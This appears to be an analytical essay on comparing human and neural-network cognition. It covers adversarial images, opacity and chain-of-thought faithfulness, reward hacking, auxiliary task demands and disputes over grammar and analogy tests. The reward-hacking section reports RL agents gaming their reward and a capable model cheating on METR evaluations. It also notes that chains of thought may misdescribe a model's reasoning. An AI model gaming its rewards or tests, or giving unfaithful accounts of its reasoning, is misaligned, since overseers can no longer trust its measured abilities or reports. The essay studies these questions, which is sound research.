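An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then added noise too faint for people to see, and the network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Critics took this as a sign that networks don't learn the categories people learn, even when they label ordinary photographs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such a classifier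 to a Potemkin village, a row of façades with nothing behind them.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe the standard way to make these images. Researchers take a trained network and a label they want it to give, and search for small changes that make this label more probable:

choose δ to maximize P(target label | x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

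Here x is the image, written as a list of red, green and blue brightness values for each pixel, and δ is the list of changes to those values. The limit ε is usually small compared with the range of possible values, 0 to 255.

A simplified example shows how invisible changes can have a large effect. Suppose an image has 150,000 brightness values, and the network's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Raising or lowering each value by 1 at random typically moves the score by only about 0.04, because most of the effects cancel out. Raising every value with a positive weight by 1 and lowering the rest by 1 increases the score by 15. When the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, that increase multiplies the odds of "gibbon" by more than three million. Real networks do more than add up pixels, but small changes can accumulate in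 them in a similar way.

Simple processing, such as rotating or smoothing the image, often undoes the effect of the noise. Buckner thinks this suggests that the networks are too sensitive to fine detail, because they respond to exact pixel values. "Rubbish images" are harder to defend against. These are patterns that mean nothing to people but networks confidently classify as, for example, a bagel or a robin. Adversarial images also often fool networks other than the one they were made for, including networks with different designs and training data, so they can't be just a quirk of one model.

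### Can people see what the network sees?

Buckner first replies that the networks' labels may be less alien than they seem. He relies on *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, in which Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed such images to about 1,800 people in eight experiments. In most of these, they asked participants to guess how a machine had labelled the images. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 rubbish images, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another image. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

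Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking like it *is* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anybody thinking it is one. The networks could not make this distinction because they had to choose from a list of labels that did not include "none of these". Buckner concludes that a network may be right about what a pattern resembles. He adds that young children and adult chimpanzees also struggle to separate appearance from identity, and that nobody had tried to train these networks to do so. His earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, describes the mistake as comparing a network's intuitive judgment with a person's reflective one.

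Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance, whereas Dujmović and colleagues calculated how often people agreed with it on average.

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
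|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random label | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs altered in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
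| Altered 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the tasks with 48 labels. A person guessing at random would match the network on one of 48 images on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the network, and so did half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network by this method. Of the 335 people who did these two tasks, none matched the network on 24 or more images. Both calculations are correct, and people's guesses are related to the network's labels, but only weakly.

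Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people had simply ruled out labels that obviously didn't fit. For ten of the rubbish images, they offered the network's label alongside three others that shared some visible feature with the picture. One image showed a bright orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People picked the network's label only 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random.

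This result weakens Buckner's defence. The network had to name an object because it had no "none of these" option, but it could still have divided its confidence among the four things that an orange curve resembles. Instead it gave one of its thousand labels more than 99%. If the network's labels reflect resemblance, it is a different resemblance from the one people see.

In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like images, and people's choices matched the networks' no more often than chance. They also selected 20 images on which ten networks largely agreed. A random pair of these networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were plausible. Buckner's claim that people can predict the labels of rubbish images "with high accuracy" therefore holds at best for easy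 choices between two labels. In the published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone conclude only that this challenge to human–machine similarity "may not be as simple as it appears".

They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They thought such cases may reflect the limits of human eyes, or even of computer monitors, rather than a difference in how people and machines classify objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks fool networks with changes to an image's colours or an object's pose that people notice but ignore.

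Veerabadran and colleagues found that even subtle noise has some effect on people. In one experiment, nearly 400 participants saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers had added noise to one version to push networks towards a label such as "cat", and added a mirror image of that noise to the other as a control. Participants could look for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like version. Their choices were biased in the same direction as the networks', by 5 to 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

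People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the same kind of noise that slightly biases a person's choice between two nearly identical pictures can completely change a network's answer. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge this difference and set it aside, because they wanted to know whether people were sensitive to the noise at all.

The comparison is also unfair to the networks because researchers design the noise by measuring how a network responds to tiny changes, which they can't do with a human brain. People have mostly been shown images designed to fool machines. The closest thing to an attack on a brain may be a study by Yuan and colleagues, which Veerabadran and colleagues describe. Yuan's team trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter images. Both monkeys and people responded to the alterations as the network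 predicted, although the changes were not subtle. People may therefore have undiscovered weaknesses, but this doesn't show that their vision is as fragile as the networks'.

### Whether the network's answer is a mistake

Buckner's second reply is more radical. He suggests that the network may have noticed something that really does help to classify images, and that people simply can't see it. The evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from an image, such as how furry the thing in it looks. With y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for everything else, a feature f is useful if it tends to go along with the right answer, and robustly useful if it still does so after the most damaging small change δ:

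useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

E stands for the average over all images. A feature that meets only the first condition helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can use it to make the network misclassify images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such features by adding noise to training images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, until a network put each image in a wrong category. They then relabelled each image with that category, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong categories at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% from guessing.

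A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. Every category had a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs, for instance, became "cats". A network that learned what dogs look like to people would call every ordinary dog a cat and fail the test. The network trained on these labels still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the invisible noise, and the noise must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because only a human standard of similarity makes these patterns seem illegitimate.

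Buckner compares a network that uses such features to Einstein, who saw things in equations that others did not. He also suggests that AlphaFold, a program that outperformed specialists at predicting how proteins fold, may have succeeded by detecting patterns too complex for people. He thinks only anthropocentrism could justify dismissing a predictive feature because people can't use it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) challenges this view. Ilyas and colleagues had tested the features only with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Li and colleagues also trained networks by three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They measured how much of its normal accuracy each network kept when it learned from only robust or only non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust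 features kept at least 79% under every method, while those trained on non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst method. They call the non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they help under one way of training and are nearly useless under others.

A defender of Buckner could object that a feature doesn't have to work with every training method to be real. Li and colleagues partly justify their requirement by saying that features people use should work across methods, which comes close to using people as the standard again. Their comparison is still informative, since both sets of features came from networks with supervised training and only the robust set carried over well. The non-robust features do predict labels in new photographs, but this alone doesn't show that they reveal something deep about dogs or cats, since a hospital's name printed on an X-ray might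 also predict a diagnosis. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether such features are real aspects of the world.

By 2026 researchers had not solved the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that after ten years of research, networks are still far less robust than human vision, at least against the noise that fools networks. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), current commercial models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports misleading ten leading commercial models with changes it calls imperceptible. These models answer in their own words and can say they are unsure, so a forced choice between labels can't explain their mistakes.

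Making a network more robust does not necessarily make it classify as people do. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took 17 networks that resist adversarial noise and tested them on images designed to make other networks disagree. The networks agreed with human participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas the participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This comparison is fair in Buckner's sense because it measures how much people disagree instead of assuming they all give the same answer.

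### Whether people can explain themselves

Critics also call deep networks "black boxes" because a network can have hundreds of layers and billions of adjustable numbers, and it is hard to say what any one of them contributes to a decision. Buckner objects that critics seldom specify what sort of explanation they want, who it is for, or how anyone would recognize it. He also thinks that opacity should count against networks only if some alternative is less opaque, and critics usually have an adult human in mind as the alternative.

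People who ask for an explanation of a decision may want its cause or a reason to think it was right, and Buckner separates the two. We commonly treat them as the same when people explain their own decisions, because we assume that people can look inward and report what moved them. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments are one reason to doubt this, and Buckner adds others. In studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, researchers showed an instruction such as "get up and walk" only to the right hemisphere. The patient got up, and the left hemisphere, which handles most language, then supplied a plausible but false reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swap the option a participant chose for another. Most participants readily explain why they chose the substitute, often without noticing the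 swap.

Some of the evidence that neural networks are strange has a human or animal parallel. One technique adjusts an image until it excites a particular unit in a network as much as possible. The resulting images look like odd hybrids, which Google's researchers named "pig-snails" and "camel-birds". When other researchers applied a similar technique to neurons in a live monkey, they got similarly odd images. People can't produce such images by introspection, so it is unfair to compare these images with what people say about their own thoughts.

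People don't even seem to prefer accurate explanations. Buckner describes a system that plays the video game *Frogger* and justifies its moves with phrases learned from human players. These justifications had no direct causal link to the moves, but users preferred them to a plain statement of each move or the numbers the program had used to calculate it, and their approval fell as the explanations became more accurate.

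This evidence defeats the claim that a system must understand its own workings to be intelligent. It is less useful to someone whose loan application a network has rejected. That person wants to know what caused the decision, and learning that a bank clerk might also have given a false reason doesn't help. Buckner accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. People also know a great deal about how other people tend to behave, even without accurate explanations, and have much less experience with networks. But networks are less opaque than people in one respect, because researchers can record every signal inside a network, switch parts of it off and run it again on the same input, which they can't do with a person.

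Chains of thought have changed the comparison between language models and people. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. One test is to add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. This resembles asking shoppers why they chose a pair of stockings when its position on the table influenced their choice. Another test is to edit the written reasoning and see whether the final answer changes.

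The second test has no equivalent for explanations people give after acting, because those explanations come too late to affect the action. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, so it could be more faithful than human explanations usually are. But it may not be, and a model may misdescribe even how it added two numbers. Researchers therefore have to measure faithfulness for each kind of task, and can't infer it from evidence that people confabulate.

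### People who game their rewards

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trying things and receiving a reward signal that its programmers designed. Sometimes it earns the reward in a way they didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. One network, trained to move a simulated two-legged cheetah forward, learned to make it fall over and flail its legs so that it flopped along on its back. Another, at OpenAI, played a boat-racing game in which bonus items raised the score. It steered the boat in tight circles to collect the items as they reappeared, and never finished the race. Critics say such networks lack common sense and don't really understand the task.

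Buckner replies that people also exploit poorly designed rewards. In the game *Fallout 4*, players discovered that building things earned a little experience, and some spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues until they filled a town. Game designers treat such behavior as a flaw in the rewards, not as evidence that players can't understand the game, and may need dozens of attempts to fix it. Buckner sees the same pattern outside games, when people pursue step counts, social media likes or university rankings at the expense of what these numbers are supposed to measure. He suggests giving networks a richer set of signals like those animals evolved, including fatigue, surprise and embarrassment.

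The statue builders, however, know what the game is about, and most could play it normally if a friend asked them to. Nothing in the boat example shows that the network could have finished a race. A researcher could find out by changing the reward and measuring how much the network had to relearn. If it adapted almost at once, the circling would have hidden an ability it already had. If it had to start from nothing, the critics would be right that it had never learned to race. Buckner's examples show only that a system that hacks its reward may still have the ability in question.

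The same uncertainty now affects measurements of the most capable models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, and it did not regard any of the three figures as robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure treats the model as unable to do the work honestly, which cheating doesn't show either. As with the cheating student, the remedy is to retest the model under supervision.

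### What a shared flaw can prove

All four criticisms rely on the assumption, seldom stated, that nothing with the flaw in question could have a mind like ours or the ability under discussion. If people have the flaw too, the assumption is false and the criticism fails. Pointing to human weaknesses is therefore a sound reply, but it doesn't show that the machine has the ability. A thermostat can't accurately explain its reasons either, and nobody takes this as a sign of intelligence. Buckner acknowledges at the start that he is not trying to establish a deep similarity between networks and human minds by answering the networks' critics.

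At the end of the paper, Buckner goes further and says that unbiased assessments would score people and networks similarly on all four criteria. His evidence doesn't support this, because showing that two scores are similar requires measuring both, and for most of the paper he shows only that the human score isn't perfect. A critic can still make the weaker claim that nothing with this much of the flaw has the ability. Everyone forgets things, but doctors still distinguish ordinary forgetfulness from dementia. Researchers have compared people and networks most carefully on adversarial images, where the difference is large.

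A critic who falls back on a difference in degree also needs a reason for drawing the line at a particular point, or the difference doesn't matter. Without a reason, "too much" may just mean "more than people". For a self-driving car that has to read road signs, the line could depend on how many accidents a given error rate would cause, and the same line would apply to human drivers. Whether a network has the concept of a panda is harder to settle this way, because people don't agree on how many mistakes one can make and still have the concept.

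The criticisms would also prove different things if they were correct. Data hunger concerns how a system acquired an ability, opacity concerns what others can find out about the system, and reward hacking concerns what it pursues. Only adversarial examples bear directly on whether a network has learned the category that its correct answers suggest. Buckner's replies are therefore most convincing on the three criticisms that are least relevant to competence.

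### "Real" and "genuine"

Buckner warns readers to be suspicious when a critic says that a machine lacks "real" learning or "genuine" intelligence. He thinks these adjectives are "baldly honorific", in that they express approval and a critic can change the standard for deserving them at any time. Words such as "gold" are different because they name a category in nature whose properties scientists can investigate.

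Buckner's example is a 2018 paper in which Bringsjord and colleagues denied that deep networks really learn. They required a learner to be able to use formal definitions to demonstrate what it has learned, as a mathematics student might when proving a theorem. By this standard, children don't really learn to walk, talk or recognize objects. Buckner thinks the critics were interested in one special kind of learning and treated it as the only kind.

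He thinks such definitions cause practical problems. They steer researchers towards systems built on explicit rules, which have tended to fail in situations their programmers didn't foresee. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't have played any other game without complete reprogramming. Strict definitions can also lead people to assume answers to questions that experiments should decide. Studies found, for instance, that students doing mathematics rely on perception and pattern-matching more than anyone would have guessed without experiments. And when a machine meets the standard, the critic can raise it again, perhaps beyond what people can do.

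The warning about words like "genuine" is useful, but it is too broad if it condemns them altogether. People also use "genuine" to exclude success by the wrong means, as when a teacher asks whether a student genuinely knows the material or copied the answers. Raising a standard can also be reasonable. If a program passes a test by memorizing the answers, critics are right to want a better test. But they should be able to replace the adjective with a description of what the machine should do, and ordinary people should meet that description. Enthusiasts who say a model shows "genuine reasoning" should provide the same kind of description.

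### What Buckner leaves open

Buckner sets aside three other criticisms that may be more serious than the four he answers. One is that networks lack compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements into new representations as needed. Someone who understands "red" and "cube" can understand "red cube" without having seen one. Critics also say that what networks learn does not transfer to radically different tasks, and that networks can't tell causes from correlations. Buckner treats all three as open empirical questions. He also sets language aside, noting elsewhere that human-like grammar may have to be defined by human ability because it is probably unique to people.

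These questions are harder to answer by pointing to human failings, because they concern things that people often do well. The statue builder in *Fallout 4* can stop playing and apply what she knows about money to her household budget. A network that could never do anything comparable would lack an important human ability, even if people perform badly in other respects. Buckner mentions that some networks have had success at identifying causes when trained to do so, but he doesn't claim that this settles the matter. He expects comparative bias to affect these debates too. A fair test of causal reasoning would have to include ordinary people, since many of them also mistake correlation for causation.

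## Failures caused by the demands of the task

An evaluator who sets a fair criterion can still reach a false verdict by overlooking what Millière and Rathkopf call the "persistent possibility" that a failure has an incidental cause. They call this mistake auxiliary oversight, and give the mirror test as a parallel from animal research. Researchers put a visible mark on an animal and watch whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that leaves the mark alone may be unable to recognize itself, or it may not care about the mark.

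Experiments can lead researchers to underestimate a model's abilities in two ways. They may give models less support than people, for example by letting only the people practise first. Or they may include a step that is trivial for people but not for models. Testing both under the same conditions prevents the first problem but not the second, just as a written exam is unfair to someone who can't hold a pen even if everyone gets the same questions.

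The linguist Roni Katzir doubts that competence and performance can differ in a language model. A person who makes a slip can often correct it with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities for the same input no matter how much time passes, so Katzir concludes that its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy (2023) reply in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that a model's probabilities may contain information that its answers to questions do not reflect. They also point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt (the text a user gives the model) includes a few examples. Katzir is right about a single fixed input, but evaluators choose the input, and a model that fails with one input can succeed with another.

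### When a demand is auxiliary

An auxiliary task demand is an ability that a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity that the researchers want to measure.

Both parts are necessary, because many changes that lower a score only make the test harder. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, illustrate this with arithmetic. Larger numbers make a sum more difficult, but handling them is part of arithmetic. Turning the same sum into a story about apples adds reading as an auxiliary demand. A test with fewer auxiliary demands therefore measures the ability more directly, but it isn't necessarily easier.

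Researchers can check the first part of the test by running an experiment with and without the demand. The second part depends on how they define the capacity, so researchers who disagree about the criterion can also disagree about which demands are auxiliary.

Whether a demand matters also depends on who is taking the test. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a failure shows a flaw in the competence itself if it comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes. If it comes from other parts, the task has made a demand that is not trivial for that system. For example, anxiety can make a student fail a test, but it plays no part in solving the problems on a good day. The rule is sensible, but researchers often don't know which parts of a model produce its successes.

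### Asking a model about grammar

Hu and Levy used the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" to compare two ways of testing grammar. (Millière and Rathkopf credit this example to Hu and Frank.) In the direct method, researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences. In the second, they ask the model which sentence is better English and tell it to answer "1" or "2". Linguists call this answer a metalinguistic judgment because it is a statement about language. To answer correctly, the model has to be sensitive to subject-verb agreement, but it also has to interpret the question and connect its answer to the right sentence.

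Across six models and several tasks, the direct method nearly always gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model has not learned a rule.

Hu and Frank then asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding task for each.

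| Ability | Less demanding version | More demanding version | Did size change the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Compare the probabilities of set answers to a digit puzzle | Write the missing digits | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer | Write the answer | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Measure the probability of a passage's last word | Measure it after a question asking for the word | Yes (p = 0.005) |
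| Grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Say which sentence is more correct | Yes (p = 0.046) |

For the three abilities that they scored as right or wrong, they measured the gap in log odds:

demand gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

Here a is the accuracy on the less demanding version and b is the accuracy on the more demanding one. Suppose a small model scores 80% and 55%, and a large one scores 90% and 85%. The small model's gap is 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19, and the large model's is 2.20 − 1.73 = 0.47. In the real data, the gap was generally smaller for larger models. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. Both abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding versions.

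The grammar result, which Millière and Rathkopf rely on, is the weakest of the three significant results. It only just reached the usual threshold of 0.05, and the gap hardly changed with size in two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, where models of every size scored near chance on the prompted question. Hu and Frank used one wording for each prompted task. Their models had no extra training to follow instructions, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots, which do have such training.

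The reflective reasoning task also shows that a higher score isn't always a more accurate one. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. Small models gave the correct answers slightly more probability than the tempting ones, but they strongly favoured answers that were neither. On the forced choice, they earned credit for ranking two answers that they were unlikely to write. This is weak evidence of a hidden ability to reflect, since a model that ranked the two answers at random would also be right half the time.

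### The dispute over grammatical judgments

In a study published in 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three OpenAI models (the GPT-3 versions davinci2 and davinci3, and ChatGPT-3.5) whether English sentences were grammatically correct, and compared the answers with those of 80 people. The models tended to answer yes whether or not a sentence was grammatical, and they often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question. The people were more accurate and consistent.

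Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reexamined the 80 sentences. They paired each with a new sentence that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to the two. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except for sentences with center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People did badly on those sentences too, with 47.1% accuracy. It is easy to miss, for example, that "the tailor" has no verb in "The shirt that the tailor who the police had questioned needed to be cleaned."

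Hu and colleagues found that the models' probabilities also predicted which sentences people accepted. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, which is higher for less probable sentences. The higher a sentence's surprisal compared with its partner's, the fewer people called it grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

They also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had counted "themselves" as an error when it referred to one person, but some English speakers use it that way. The key also marked sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, though 43% of participants accepted them.

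Finally, people in the original experiment pressed one of two keys, while the models answered freely and the researchers classified their replies. When Hu and colleagues gave models the wording that people had seen, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people by the original answer key. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance on these explicit judgments, even though their probabilities separated the paired sentences well.

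### The critics' reply

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that Hu and colleagues had applied different standards to people and models. People had judged single sentences, whereas the models were scored on comparisons between two. They argued that if probability measures grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, close to the 59% and 56% the models had scored when asked for judgments. When they repeated the analysis with the probabilities from Hu and Frank's 13 models, accuracy was between 55% and 61%.

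But a single cut-off would work badly even for a model perfectly sensitive to grammar, because probability also depends on what a sentence is about. The surprisal values in this invented example illustrate the problem.

| Sentence | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|
| The cat is asleep | 20 |
| The cat are asleep | 26 |
| The ocelot is somnolent | 45 |
| The ocelot are somnolent | 51 |

In both pairs the grammatical sentence is 2⁶ = 64 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. Yet no probability cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly, because the ungrammatical sentence about the cat is far more probable than the grammatical one about the ocelot. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) builds this point into a theory that a string's probability reflects both its grammar and its message. The theory predicts that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical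 sentences poorly when the sentences are unrelated and better when they are matched pairs. The overlap the critics found is therefore not evidence that the models failed to learn grammar.

The critics anticipated this defence and replied that anyone who makes it concedes their point, because people don't need a second sentence to judge the first. The models also gave each sentence a probability on its own. But the researchers had to choose a suitable second sentence and compare the two probabilities, so they did part of the work that a person does when judging a single sentence.

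The critics also argue, less convincingly, that it is hard to see judging sentences as a demanding task because people find it extremely easy. But a task may be easy for people and hard for a model, which is the second route to auxiliary oversight.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The critics say they never claimed that language models can't learn grammatical generalizations, only that the tested models couldn't judge certain sentences as well as people. Making such judgments can be an auxiliary demand if the capacity being tested is sensitivity to agreement and similar patterns, but not if it is the ability to make the judgments. The paired sentences are good evidence that the models were sensitive to these patterns. Neither result supports a general conclusion that the models do or don't know English.

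The critics also checked the raw answers behind the matched-wording experiment. The instructions told models to answer C for correct and N for incorrect, but one reply was a sentence about meeting John and Karen followed by C. Hu and colleagues had counted it as correct. When the critics marked all such replies wrong, people were again more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3. The newer models still did better than people, although the critics noted that the test sentences had been available online by then and could have been in the newer models' training data.

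### Later models and grammar

The critics' follow-up found much better judgments in a larger model. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) gave 40 of the sentences to ChatGPT-4 ten times each in September 2023. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies that it rejected only about two-thirds of the ungrammatical ones. It beat people only on the grammatical sentences, and it was slightly more likely than they were to change its answer when asked again (12.5% compared with 9.6%). The improvement fits Hu and Frank's account, under which a more capable model should cope better with the demand of giving an explicit judgment. It doesn't confirm that account, because the larger model may also have learned more grammar or seen the test.

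The more recent *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 rated sentences with perfect accuracy in two English constructions and 83% accuracy in a third, which involves coordination, as in "What did Mary buy and John sell?" In Norwegian, its accuracy on the coordinated construction was only 29%.

According to *Explain-then-Process* (2025), models asked to judge a sentence explicitly often begin by paraphrasing or translating it, which can obscure the feature they are supposed to judge. If a model restates "Every child have studied" as "All the children have studied," it has removed the error before looking for it. This would be a more specific auxiliary cause of failure than a general difficulty with prompts. The paper also reports that the gap between using language well and judging it is largest in smaller models.

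Leivada and Günther later co-wrote *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same texts to 313 people and 25 models, including GPT-5, in four languages. In one text, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got €50. The expected answer is no, because people usually take such a promise to mean "only if." Under strict logic the answer is open, since Paul might have earned the money another way.

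People generally drew the everyday inference, while some models followed strict logic and others applied one reading to every sentence. Even if the models mistook a question about everyday meaning for a logic exercise, the two-part test makes it hard to treat the wording of the question as an auxiliary demand. Morosi and colleagues wanted to measure the capacity to understand what speakers mean beyond their literal words, and understanding what a questioner means requires that same capacity.

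### Nested sentences and unequal preparation

People and models saw slightly different questions in the grammar dispute, and they had different amounts of preparation in a dispute over nested sentences. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models could match verbs to their subjects across embedded clauses. In "The dogs that the girl near the trees feeds are friendly," the verb "feeds" belongs with "girl," although the plural "trees" is closer, and "are" belongs with "dogs." Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than the models on the hardest sentences of this kind.

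Lampinen objected that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received only the sentences. He added a few examples to the models' prompts as a substitute for that training. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

Anyone who discounts the models' success because the examples might have taught them the skill, instead of showing them what the task was, should also discount the people's success, because their training might have done the same. A few examples are also unlikely to teach subject–verb agreement to a model that had not already learned it, although they might reveal a pattern in the test sentences that a model could exploit. Examples with much shallower nesting than the test items would reduce that risk,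 because copying their pattern would not be enough to handle the deeper sentences.

Lampinen's result means that the original comparison can't show that people handle nesting better than models, but it doesn't prove that models process nested clauses as people do. Researchers don't always have to give a model examples, but if they want to know how it performs without preparation, they should test people without preparation too.

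Later studies used harder questions about similar sentences. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested how well models understood center-embedded sentences at six levels of complexity. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all significantly less accurate at the sixth level than at the first. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compared models with people on seven kinds of difficult sentence, including doubly center-embedded ones. People averaged 28.3%, while the best model, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, reached 88.9%.

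These tests measure comprehension, not agreement, so they don't directly settle the dispute between Lakretz and Lampinen. They do show that the best models are no longer worse than people at complex sentences. They also make it hard to defend a criterion that requires perfect handling of deep nesting, because most people would fail it. Linguists have long attributed such human failures to limited memory rather than to a lack of grammar for embedded clauses. A critic who attributes a model's decline at greater depths to missing competence needs a reason to reject a similar explanation for the model.

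### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

The dispute over analogies concerns a step that may be much harder for models than for people. In a letter-string analogy, one string changes into another and the solver has to change a third string in the same way. If "a b c" becomes "a b d," then "i j k" should become "i j l." In 2023 Webb and two colleagues reported that language models matched or exceeded average human performance on these puzzles and several other kinds of analogy.

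Critics suspected that the models were relying on similar puzzles in their training data. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), therefore put the alphabet in a random order, beginning x y l k w b f z. They also made some changes span two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell also used shuffled alphabets in 2024. In both studies the models did worse than with the normal alphabet, and the critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

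Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled puzzles require counting as well as analogy. They argued that a model has to count through the new alphabet to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. They also pointed out that their original tests had included puzzles made from scratch, among them one with digits out of their usual order, on which GPT-3 had done better than people.

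To test this explanation, they gave Hodel and West's puzzles to people and to two versions of GPT-4, one of which could write and run code. About a hundred people solved puzzles with steps of one letter, and about a hundred others solved puzzles with steps of two. People did significantly better than GPT-4 without code, but not than GPT-4 with code. GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to and used it only to find the letters' positions.

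GPT-4's wrong answers followed a valid but simpler rule 46% of the time, compared with 39% for the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. A model with no grasp of analogy would be unlikely to make so many errors of this kind.

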